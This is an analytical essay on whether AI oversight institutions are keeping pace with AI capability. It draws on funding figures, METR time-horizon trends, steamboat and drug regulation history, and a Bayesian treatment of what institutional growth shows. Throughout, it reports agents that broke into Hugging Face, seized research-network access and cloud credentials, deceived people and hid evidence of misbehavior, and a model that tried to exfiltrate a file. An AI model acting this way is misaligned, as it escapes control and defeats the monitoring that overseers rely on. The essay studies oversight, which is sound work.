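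The recurrence in September also counts against OpenAI, though less than a second attack on an outside company would have. No security team can prevent every configuration error, and OpenAI contained this one quickly. But the new controls were supposed to stop any single failure from giving a model internet access, and they either were incomplete or did not work as planned.

OpenAI's record of pausing work supports both readings. Stopping work set the company back, which makes it more convincing than a promise. But OpenAI decided when to stop, what to exempt and when to restart, and no outside body had to agree that the restart was safe.

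OpenAI also found that its production software and instructions could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents in the July attack, about seven would still have taken part. A single agent had started the message board, so even a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough without monitoring.

The public evidence isn't enough to determine how much harm the other incidents did. OpenAI notified more than 100 organizations, but some may not have suffered damage, and the more than 80 losses of control it has acknowledged may range from trivial to serious. No one outside the companies can tell how many incidents remain undiscovered. A rising count of known incidents could mean that agents are getting worse or that companies are searching harder.

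It's also unclear how common the problem is at companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said that a model from Alibaba had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test, but Cohere competes with Alibaba. A company that reports no incidents may have safer agents, or it may have searched its records less thoroughly than OpenAI did after July.

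Finally, outsiders can't tell how much the safety institutions influenced the pauses. OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop, since the agents had also taken over part of its research network and gained access to its cloud credentials. It might have paused even without evaluators, safety institutes or disclosure laws.

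## Whether oversight is growing as fast as the systems it oversees

Three people carried out the independent investigation of an attack by about 700 agents, and they had to use AI for most of the reading. Organizations like theirs are growing quickly, but so are the companies and systems they examine.

### Money and staff for oversight

In August 2026 METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million to it in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. This is also far more than METR had hoped for in its November 2025 progress report, which estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026 (METR, 2025). The commitments may cover several years, so METR's yearly budget has not necessarily grown fivefold, but money is clearly less scarce than it was. METR had received its first large grant less than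 two years earlier, when the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists, committed about $38 million to METR and RAND together (RAND, 2024).

Other groups are growing too. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, received general grants of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. AVERI, the think tank that promotes audits, began with $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to fund a staff of 14, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, CNBC reported.

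Britain started its AI taskforce in 2023 with £100 million. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American center in 2024, and the draft House bill of June 2026 would allow it $100 million a year. The European AI Office has stronger powers than either, but before enforcement began, Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donors' money, judged that the Office lacked the capacity to use them.

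METR lists the UK AI Security Institute among its donors and has a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss of control, so both public bodies rely partly on the same small staff. That staff has grown much more slowly than the funding. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described METR as a 30-person nonprofit in April 2026, and CNBC counted fewer than 50 full-time employees in October.

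Safety is also a small part of AI research. The best-known estimate, from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, is that about 2% of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety. This estimate is old and leaves out companies' unpublished work, so the current share could be quite different.

### Spending and progress at the companies

Koivula and Tlaie put one company's capital spending in 2025 at up to $100 billion. At that rate, the company would spend the equivalent of METR's $71 million in about six hours. Spending has risen since. Garfinkle (2026) reported in *87.5% of venture dollars went to AI. The rest fought over scraps* that venture investors have also put most of their money into AI.

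Progress in AI capabilities is harder to measure than spending. METR usually measures it by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In METR's original data, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). The pace seems to have quickened. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months before METR's latest update, released on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts it at 3.6 months in that update and reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

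These numbers are very uncertain, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom. That is 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling, so Lee could not tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

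METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found separate evidence of acceleration. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Its best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors). But the estimate covers tasks with clear goals, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

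thezvi points out that the acceleration is obvious only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Outsiders who followed the public ones could reasonably have concluded that nothing had changed. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, who now works at METR, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If specialists can be this far off, lawmakers are unlikely to do better.

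### The wait for audits in Illinois

Illinois will require audits from 2028, about 18 months after it adopted its law. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will double 4.5 times in that period, and 2^4.5 is about 23. Other doubling times give quite different results:

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 18 months | What a task of one working day becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
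| 7 months | METR's original trend, 2019–2025 | 6-fold | 6 working days |
| 4 months | The rate before the November update | 23-fold | 23 working days, or about a month |
| 3.6 months | The November 2026 update | 32-fold | 32 working days, or over six weeks |

Recent measurements cannot confirm that growth will continue at any of these rates. METR's November update found that the trend had continued on tasks that software can check. Models were weaker at work that needs judgment, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends in that kind of work to remain hard to establish, Newsroom America reports. OpenAI has found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

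A model that can complete tasks 23 times as long is not necessarily 23 times as dangerous. A model that can program alone for a month may be no better at designing a weapon than one that can do so for only a day, although it has more time to do damage before anyone checks on it.

The delay gives auditors time to hire and train people. It does the most harm to details the law fixes in advance. If a law names a particular test, every model may pass it by the time the law takes effect, but a duty to have outsiders examine a company's most capable current systems would still make sense. The gap between audits also matters, because if task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly audits.

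### Why spending ratios mislead

Oversight does not have to grow as fast as the industry, because checking something can take far less work than building it. A company that buys ten times as many chips doesn't need ten times as many auditors. An auditor checking whether coding agents skip approval 2% of the time needs a random sample of about 150 changes, whether the agents made 10,000 or 10 million.

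Small projects can also change large products. According to Founders Pledge, the small nonprofit FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused when someone made the same request directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge supports FAR.AI with a $500,000 grant for its next tests, so it has a reason to present the results favorably.

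Some kinds of checking take more work as models improve. To calibrate a time horizon, METR has to find out how long its tasks take people. If three people each attempt 31 tasks of 40 hours, they need 3,720 hours, or just under two years of full-time work. If the tasks become 23 times as long, the same exercise takes about 43 years of work. A well-funded evaluator could hire enough people to do the tasks in parallel, but each task would still take 23 weeks, and companies would probably have released several new models by then.

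### What money cannot quickly buy

Trained people are the clearest shortage. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it had struggled to hire enough researchers despite substantial funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR had about 35 employees at the time and offered salaries of up to $503,000. It later described strong interest from candidates in its progress report for March to June 2026, but even an organization that doubles its staff every year will be only 2.8 times as large after 18 months, and its experienced people will have spent much of that time training new hires.

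Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. Placing six at each of the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report would take 24 people, about half of METR's staff. Even six may be too few for one company. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their capacity keeping up with Anthropic's documents. He notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice.

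More access also requires more security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to reach public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but a small nonprofit that holds several companies' secrets will attract more capable attackers.

Money helps even less with standards and access. People need experience of many audits before they can agree on what a good one looks like, and the field has hardly begun to gain it. Where the law gives evaluators no right of access, a company can refuse them however well funded they are.

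Time to test models between releases may be the scarcest resource for oversight. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before Anthropic released it in September. Several evaluators say an evaluation often needs 20 business days. METR used five tasks and called the result preliminary.

Reviews of a company's overall risk take longer. Anthropic's risk report of August 14 runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR published its two reviews of that report 67 and 83 days later, on October 20 and November 5. By then Anthropic had finished training two more models. METR used data from the newer models to measure the speed of progress, but its conclusion about catastrophic risk applied only to the July models. If AI further shortens the time between models, reviews will have to get faster to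 stay as current as they are now.

### Whether AI can help the auditors

AI tools could relieve some of these shortages because they are good at much of the routine work in an audit, such as reading logs, rerunning tests and searching code for flaws. METR has published Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a very large scale, so that others, including at least one government body, can use it.

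The tools are much worse at deciding what to test. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Still, METR rated Opus 5.5 and other recent models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging a safety case probably takes a similar skill, because the auditor has to notice when evidence doesn't support a conclusion.

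Even excellent tools would speed up a whole audit less than they speed up individual tasks. Suppose an audit takes ten weeks, with five for reading records and running tests and five for negotiating access, interviewing staff and reaching conclusions. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the audit still takes five and a half weeks. Something similar may be happening in AI development. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's progress only doubled. Self-reports like these are unreliable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that faster individual work doesn't speed up the company's overall progress by the same amount.

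Someone then has to check the tools, which can make mistakes like those METR found in its AI-assisted analysis of the Hugging Face attack. An auditor can measure such errors by planting known violations among the records. If a tool finds 45 of 50 planted violations, it probably catches about 90% of similar ones. But real violations may be better hidden, especially if another AI system hid them.

Auditors can also read a random sample of the records that the tool passed. If the tool passes a million records and people find nothing wrong in 300 of them, the 3/*n* rule for clean tests gives an upper bound of 1%, so the tool could still have missed up to 10,000 violations. A tool from a different developer is less likely to share the blind spots of the model under audit, but it may still make the same mistakes because developers use similar data and methods. These checks all need skilled people,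 so AI tools would let each auditor review more but would not end the shortage of auditors.

### How long older industries took

Oversight has lagged behind technology before, often by decades. In 1816 an explosion aboard the steamboat *Washington* killed several people on the Ohio River. Explosions became common as steamboats spread along the western rivers. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati, killing more than 100 people, and that July Congress passed its first steamboat safety law.

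The law of 1838 required regular boiler inspections but set no qualifications for inspectors or test methods. Boat owners paid the inspectors' fees. The disasters continued, and in 1852 Congress passed a much stricter law that required pressure tests, limited boiler pressure, required licenses for pilots and engineers, and put federal supervisors in charge of the inspectors. The historian John G. Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), found that deaths from explosions fell after this law. But in 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overloaded and with a hastily patched boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people.

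A law that worked reasonably well therefore came 36 years after the *Washington*, and for the last 14 of those years boats already had official inspections. A steamboat owner in 1845 could have cited those inspections as proof that the government had the danger under control.

German boiler owners needed less prompting. After an explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, according to Koivula and Tlaie. It became the first TÜV, part of a system that now inspects products from cars to medical devices. But boilers had been exploding in other countries for half a century by then, so the Germans had many earlier accidents to learn from.

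American drug regulation also advanced in stages. A 1906 law dealt mainly with false labels and contaminated products. In 1938, after the sulfanilamide deaths, Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. This requirement allowed Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to repeatedly decline to approve thalidomide in 1960 and 1961. The sedative caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, most of them in Europe. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, but Kelsey could restart the 60 days by finding the evidence incomplete. AI evaluators have no such power to extend their review when a company gives them ten days.

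Thalidomide still led to reform in the United States. A 1962 law ended automatic approval and required evidence that new drugs worked. Moving from labeling rules to this system took 56 years. As with steamboats, lawmakers mostly acted after people had died, and they could correct their mistakes because each disaster left society able to respond.

### Whether AI allows learning from accidents

Some AI risks may not give people the chance to improve oversight after a failure. A boiler explosion destroyed one boat, and the others kept running. But an AI system that escaped human control could copy itself to many computers, and a biological weapon made with AI's help could start a pandemic. METR warns in its mission statement that once the danger is obvious, events could unfold too quickly for people to respond. If the first clear failure is irreversible, oversight has to work before that failure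 happens.

AI is also changing faster than steamboats or medicines did. According to Lee, METR's estimate of the length of task a model could complete rose from four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If improving on a weak AI law took 14 years, as it did with steamboats, a great deal would have changed by the time the better law passed.

Optimists can reply that most AI harms are limited and give early warning. The agents that escaped in 2026 broke into companies and deceived people without causing a catastrophe. Fraud, biased hiring software and chatbots that encourage self-harm also hurt some people first, which is awful for them but gives others a reason to act. Responses can also be quick. Six executives signed the White House accord 11 weeks after the Hugging Face attack, while Congress passed its first steamboat law 22 years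 after the explosion on the *Washington*.

The reply is convincing for most harms and is a good reason to take near-misses seriously. But a warning helps only if someone notices it, understands it and has time to act, and OpenAI missed three warnings before the July attack. METR argued in October that tools for observing AI agents now need strong protection because the agents are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior.

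A biological attack might come without useful warning, because a failed attempt to make a weapon could leave no trace that outsiders would find, and the first successful attempt could be catastrophic. The warning therefore has to come from testing what models can do, and testers are already struggling to finish and interpret their tests before the next model arrives.

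## What the growth of institutions is evidence of

An evaluator can be short of staff, time and access and still be a sign that things are going the right way. That is roughly how optimists see the growth of AI oversight. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Institutions grow because society notices a risk.
2. As they grow, they gain the means to reduce it.
3. They reduce it in time.
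4. Growth therefore shows that people are managing the risk.

### Whether the premises are true

Good evidence suggests that people notice AI incidents. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded Apollo Research, imagined a future in which a medical AI system hacks a large computing cluster and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. The philosopher Stefan Schubert replied that this was implausible, because people understand oil spills but would be much more frightened by harm from a new technology that gets more powerful every year. Matthew Barnett recounts the exchange in *My Thoughts on the Social Response to AI Risk* (2023) and sides with Schubert. Schubert looks right so far. Within four months of OpenAI admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, there had been several investigations, a White House accord and a lawsuit.

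Attention to AI risks can also fade. Kraus observes that the statement on AI that the G7 leaders issued in 2025 does not contain the word "safety", although the G7 had produced a code of conduct about AI risks two years earlier. In 2024 leading AI companies signed a pledge at the Munich Security Conference to protect elections from AI. It expired at the end of that year, and nobody replaced it at the next conference.

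Companies sometimes build institutions without a fresh scare. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a CNN report that, before the alarm of September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test advanced models. An essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had prompted the talks. This supports the optimists because it suggests the companies were planning ahead, though an industry body can also be a way to keep governments out.

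Only a few of these institutions have the means to manage AI risks. Hatheway (*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026) points out that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. An evaluator that doubles its income may still have to borrow computing power from the companies it examines and compete with them for staff. Hatheway also argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The European AI Office can impose consequences, but most of the new bodies can't.

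The premise about timing has the least support. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* finds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This delay matters most for harms so large that there might be no chance to improve oversight afterwards.

### How much growth should change anyone's mind

The growth of institutions is evidence that AI risks are being managed only if institutions are more likely to grow when people are managing the risks than when they aren't. But institutions also grow in response to danger. For example, The Decoder reports that the early donors to AVERI, Miles Brundage's think tank, included employees of leading AI companies, whom Brundage described as people who would like to see more accountability. Their money helped AVERI grow, and they presumably gave it because they thought there was too little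 oversight.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone is 30% confident that people are managing the risks of AI. She thinks there is a 95% chance that institutions would grow if they are, and an 80% chance if they aren't, because the mounting danger would alarm people. Imagine 1,000 worlds that fit her beliefs. Institutions grow in 285 of the 300 worlds where people manage the risks, and in 560 of the 700 where they don't. Learning that institutions are growing should therefore raise her confidence only from 30% to 285 / (285 + 560), or about 34%.

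Now suppose an auditor gives a model a bad report and the company refuses to release the model, at great cost. She thinks a company would do this with probability 0.50 if people are managing the risk and 0.10 if they aren't. Her confidence that the risk is being managed should rise to 150 / (150 + 70), or about 68%.

| What she looks for | Probability if people manage the risk | Probability if they don't | Her confidence if she sees it | Her confidence if she doesn't |
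| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growing institutions | 0.95 | 0.80 | 34% | 10% |
| A costly refusal to release after a bad audit | 0.50 | 0.10 | 68% | 19% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is about 1.2 for growth and 5 for the refusal. Growth should therefore raise her confidence only slightly, but if institutions were not growing at all, her confidence should fall to about 10%, as the last column shows.

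Counting institutions separately would exaggerate the evidence. If she treated ten new institutions as independent signs, each with a ratio of 1.2, her confidence would rise to about 70%. But the same few events, such as the release of ChatGPT and the break-ins of 2026, prompted many of them, so the tenth adds very little evidence.

An optimist could reasonably reject the 0.80. If neglected dangers rarely produced institutions, and the right figure were 0.40, growth would raise her confidence to about 50%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often institutions grow around a danger that stays out of control. American steamboats had official inspectors for 14 years before Congress passed a law that worked reasonably well. But people remember inspected industries that had disasters better than those that didn't, so such examples probably make the failure rate look too high.

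### Observations that would count for more

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest real case to the costly refusal. Unlike in the example, the bad results came from the company's own tests, and OpenAI was already under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack. A company under such scrutiny might hold back a model even if its oversight was generally poor. If the probability of this decision were 0.50 under good oversight and 0.30 under poor oversight, figures that are also invented, the decision would raise her confidence from 30% to about 42%.

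Several other observations would also be better evidence than growth:

| Observation | Why it is more likely if people manage the risk | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An evaluator publishes a damaging finding, and the company renews its access on the same terms | A company that only wanted reassurance would look for another evaluator | The finding may be about a product the company had already dropped |
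| An independent reviewer decides what to redact | The company can't withhold a finding just because it is embarrassing | The reviewer may rely on the company's account of the danger |
| Insurers charge companies with bad audits much more | An insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk | Policies may exclude catastrophes |
| Evaluators stage escapes without warning the security staff, who catch them | It tests detection directly | Real escapes may be harder to spot |
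| Serious incidents per million hours of agents' work fall, with the same definition and equally thorough searches | It measures an effect, not activity | Agents may have become better at hiding |

Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* proposes an independent reviewer for cases where publication could enable harm. The public version would still contain the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement with the company. Brundage places some hope in insurers, because they could make independent evaluations a condition of cover without waiting for a law.

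OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators are harder to interpret. thezvi is pleased that OpenAI signed them voluntarily and hopes the pilot will lead to more access, but thinks OpenAI may be retreating from Altman's stronger promise. The signing by itself is mostly another example of institutional growth. A better test will come if an evaluator writes a harsh report and OpenAI has to decide whether to invite that evaluator back.

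### The optimists' case

Barnett was attacking the assumption of an "inattentive humanity" that he found in many stories about AI disaster. In 2017 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that there would be no fire alarm for human-level AI, meaning no event after which everyone would know it was time to act. Barnett thinks Yudkowsky imagined a small team building a powerful system in a basement, where the public would have seen nothing until it was too late. Instead, companies released increasingly capable systems to millions of people.

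Barnett expects a serious response because people think ahead and often listen to experts, capabilities will improve visibly over years, and people don't want to be killed. He estimated a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. These requirements could include testing a model in a simulation, or altering its internal numbers to get it "drunk" and then questioning it.

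His conclusion is more modest than the argument from growth. He does not claim that such tests would catch every deception, and he accepts that even aggressive government action could have little effect on the risk of extinction if the policies were badly designed. He worries more about hasty rules than about no rules. His example is a 1998 American copyright law that banned people from bypassing digital locks even when they weren't infringing copyright. Some critics blame it for discouraging research on cryptography.

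The evidence since 2023 is mixed. Barnett called President Biden's executive order on AI one clear sign that society was responding, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. But several states then passed their own laws, and the forecast still has eight years to run. Another objection is that people worried about AI had to campaign for the early rules, and might stop if they thought success was guaranteed. Barnett can reply that governments had other reasons to regulate AI. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021 and China regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022, both before ChatGPT. These examples show that governments will regulate AI, but not that they will focus on its worst dangers.

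Barnett's views have moved further from those of AI safety campaigners. In April 2024 he wrote in his *Quick Takes* that several of his ideas made him more optimistic about AI and less likely to support heavy regulation. In 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, which gives him a financial interest in AI progress but doesn't weaken his earlier argument.

Schubert makes a more general argument that people tend to underestimate how hard others will work to prevent a disaster they can see coming. He named this "sleepwalk bias" in 2016. One cause is that it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will react to it. Another is that people state warnings as if they were predictions. "Computers will fail on January 1, 2000" was a good warning, but it didn't come true because programmers spent years fixing the fault.

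Schubert offered this as one reason for somewhat less pessimism, and warned that an optimistic prediction can turn out wrong if it leads people to relax. He gave supporting examples, but there are also many counterexamples, such as the collapse of major fisheries despite warnings. The bias also depends on people seeing the danger in time and being able to act. Programmers knew the exact date of the millennium bug and could read the code, but AI evaluators have neither advantage.

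The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, like electricity, which would give existing institutions time to adapt. Companies in many industries, including meatpacking, mining and aviation, have cut corners on safety because others bore the cost. They stopped competing this way once regulation made them bear it themselves. On catastrophic risks, a slide from Narayanan's talk on the subject reads "We have work to do but we're on track".

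Self-driving cars are their best recent example. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, became the leader, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media is their example of a case that went badly. Companies arguably neglected safety for years, and regulators were slow to respond, partly because it is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm than to trace the cause of a crash. By this reasoning, institutions should do better against AI agents that break into computers than against chatbots that make people lonely.

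Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as an engineering problem and catastrophic loss of control as speculative. In their view, a system has to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, and people would immediately shut down and redesign a robot that stole paperclips because it had been told to hurry. The 2026 incidents partly support them, since OpenAI did shut down the models behind the July attack and redesign its controls. But nobody had granted those agents access to Hugging Face, and extending trust gradually is little protection against a system that takes access without permission. OpenAI had also let the test continue after earlier warnings.

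Narayanan and Kapoor also say their optimism could prove wrong if adoption is so rapid that regulators can't intervene in time. In 2025 they had seen no adoption that rapid in consequential work. The fastest adoption now may be inside the AI companies, which use their own models to build the next ones. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about races to develop AI than about races to deploy it, so their argument is weakest on this internal use.

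Some people adopted the view that AI is a normal technology after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology* calls this strange, because a single product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. Nor should a single break-in, though by the end of 2026 there had been many. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) concedes that the normal-technology view is probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035, but argues that AI might still change human life more than any earlier technology.

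### Institutions that exist for show

Sociologists have long doubted that an organization's formal structure reveals much about its work. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations often adopt structures because others expect them to. A safety office, for instance, can attract money and respect whether or not it makes anything safer. If its rules get in the way of daily work, the organization can keep the office and let the work go on as before, a practice called decoupling. It then avoids close inspection and measures what is easy to count. In Meyer and Rowan's example, a hospital reports how many patients it treats rather than how many it cures.

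James Westphal and Edward Zajac (2001) found decoupling in large American companies, many of which announced plans to buy back their own shares but didn't carry them out. Decoupling was more common where the chief executive had more power over the board. An AI company could set up a release committee while executives kept setting launch dates without it. Outsiders would see the committee and include it in a count of institutions.

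Structures adopted for show can later change how an organization works. Tim Hallett (2010) studied an American elementary school where a new principal began to enforce accountability rules that teachers had been free to ignore. The teachers were very unhappy, but the rules now affected their work. A determined employee, a new board or a court could likewise enforce an AI company's unused safety policy.

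Michael Power, an accounting professor, made a related argument in *The Audit Society* (1997), after auditing had spread through British hospitals, schools and universities. Inspecting the work itself is expensive, so auditors often inspect the organization's system for controlling its work. Staff then put effort into producing records that auditors can check. Power thought such audits could become rituals that reassured people without giving them much information. He also noticed that when an audit fails to prevent a scandal, the usual response is to demand more auditing. If so, audits will multiply after failures as well as successes, which is another reason to treat their growth as weak evidence.

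The Gujarat pollution trial showed that audits don't have to become rituals, though. Power's critique is a good guide to what to look for in an AI audit. Auditors can test a company's monitor by trying to get an agent past it, whereas if they read only the monitoring policy, they are just checking paperwork.

Critics of AI ethics call a similar problem "ethics washing", the use of ethical language or ethics bodies to look responsible and avoid regulation. In 2019, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied the term to a European Commission expert group on which he had served. By his account, only four of its 52 members were ethicists. He had helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons, but the published guidelines contained no red lines, only "critical concerns".

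Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, replied to this kind of criticism in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). She agreed that companies misuse ethics but objected to dismissing it for that reason, since people need moral argument to decide what the law should forbid. The EU's later AI Act also complicates Metzinger's example, because it bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring, one of the proposed red lines. The weak guidelines of 2019 evidently didn't prevent a stronger law, though it is hard to tell whether they helped.

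### Critics who think the institutions are inadequate

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors called governments' first steps promising but argued that they fell far short of what rapid progress required, and that existing governance hardly addressed AI systems that act on their own. They wanted companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics, developers to have to show that their systems were safe, and governments to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable ones.

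The EU can now demand information and restrict models, several states have passed laws, and evaluators work inside companies. But the core of the 2024 proposal is still missing, because no American or European regulator has to approve a frontier model before its developer trains or releases it. The models have also improved a great deal since then, so institutions that might have been adequate in 2024 may not be adequate now.

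Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They believe no audit could make it safe if developers build it with anything like current methods. Training rewards behavior, they argue, and developers can't see or choose the goals that produce it. Even an honest audit with complete access would, in their view, test the system only while people can still switch it off, and the danger is in how it acts once they can't. They also argue that people would not get a second attempt if the first such system had the wrong goals.

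Barnett thinks the alignment problem may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares claim, and that evidence will accumulate if it isn't, because researchers can build deliberately deceptive models and see how hard they are to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor add that defenders have advantages, since they can look inside the system and use other AI to examine it. Models' ability to recognize tests makes both replies less reassuring, but it doesn't prove Yudkowsky and Soares right. Their claim is about systems that don't exist yet, so audits of today's models can't settle it.

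Auditors would still be useful under the policy Yudkowsky and Soares want, an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. The treaty would put large computing clusters under supervision, and somebody would have to inspect them using methods that auditors are only beginning to work out, such as compute accounting.

### Whether weak assurance is worse than none

A weak audit could lead people to trust a system more than they should and lawmakers to conclude that they no longer need to act.

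Misplaced trust can cancel out an improvement in safety. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an audit leads a company to fix some flaws, cutting the chance of harm per use by 10%. If the audit also persuades customers to use the system 30% more for risky work, expected harm rises by 17% (0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17). The audit would have to cut the risk per use by about 23% to offset the extra use.

Bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show how serious this problem can become. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares the rating agencies to proposed licensed AI verifiers, which could also lose clients by being strict. He notes that the agencies' penalties came years later and never threatened their survival. An official US inquiry later found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.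 Investors who bought them because of that rating would have been better off if there had been no rating and they had been more suspicious.

Scholl points out that assigning verifiers at random, the obvious remedy, would remove the competition that is supposed to make them invent better tests. Governments could still assign audits at random and pay for research on new tests separately.

Online shopping provides more direct evidence. Benjamin Edelman (2011) found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dishonest sites had more to gain from a seal, and the standard was easy to meet. A stricter program did not show the same pattern. Research cited in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) found that such seals did increase shoppers' trust.

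The same review describes mixed results for other labels. Some studies found no effect on trust, including one on AI certification. Another found that labels increased trust in less trustworthy systems but made no difference once a system was trustworthy enough. If that result holds generally, an undeserved label would be especially damaging, because it would raise trust mainly in systems that people had good reason to doubt. In the interviews about AI labels reported in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), the most popular idea was a label from an unbiased third party. One interviewee wanted a central authority so that people couldn't invent their own labels.

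The best evidence that voluntary action can delay law comes from experiments on environmental rules. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, asked American voters, activists and officials how much they supported strict laws, such as a ban on plastic food packaging. They then described voluntary measures by companies, some modest (such as containers with 30% recycled material) and some serious (such as 70%), and asked again.

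Modest measures reduced support for strict laws in all three groups. In the simulations that Malhotra (2019) summarizes, supporters of regulation won 68% of the time when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry took a modest measure, and 4% when it took a serious one. The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they did. The White House accord of September 2026 fits this pattern worryingly well, since six major companies agreed to steps with no penalties or deadlines.

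Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found the opposite effect in two studies of voluntary practices such as selling cage-free eggs. Company announcements could increase support for a law requiring the practice, perhaps because they drew attention to the problem, but the effect depended on people's politics. Something similar may happen with AI. According to Rubio-Licht, OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER bill in Congress even though it has signed the accord.

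The public also seems hard to satisfy with private promises about AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, respondents on average preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. People who trusted technology companies were not significantly less supportive of regulation. But the survey didn't test whether a voluntary accord would change anyone's mind, and the environmental experiments suggest that it could.

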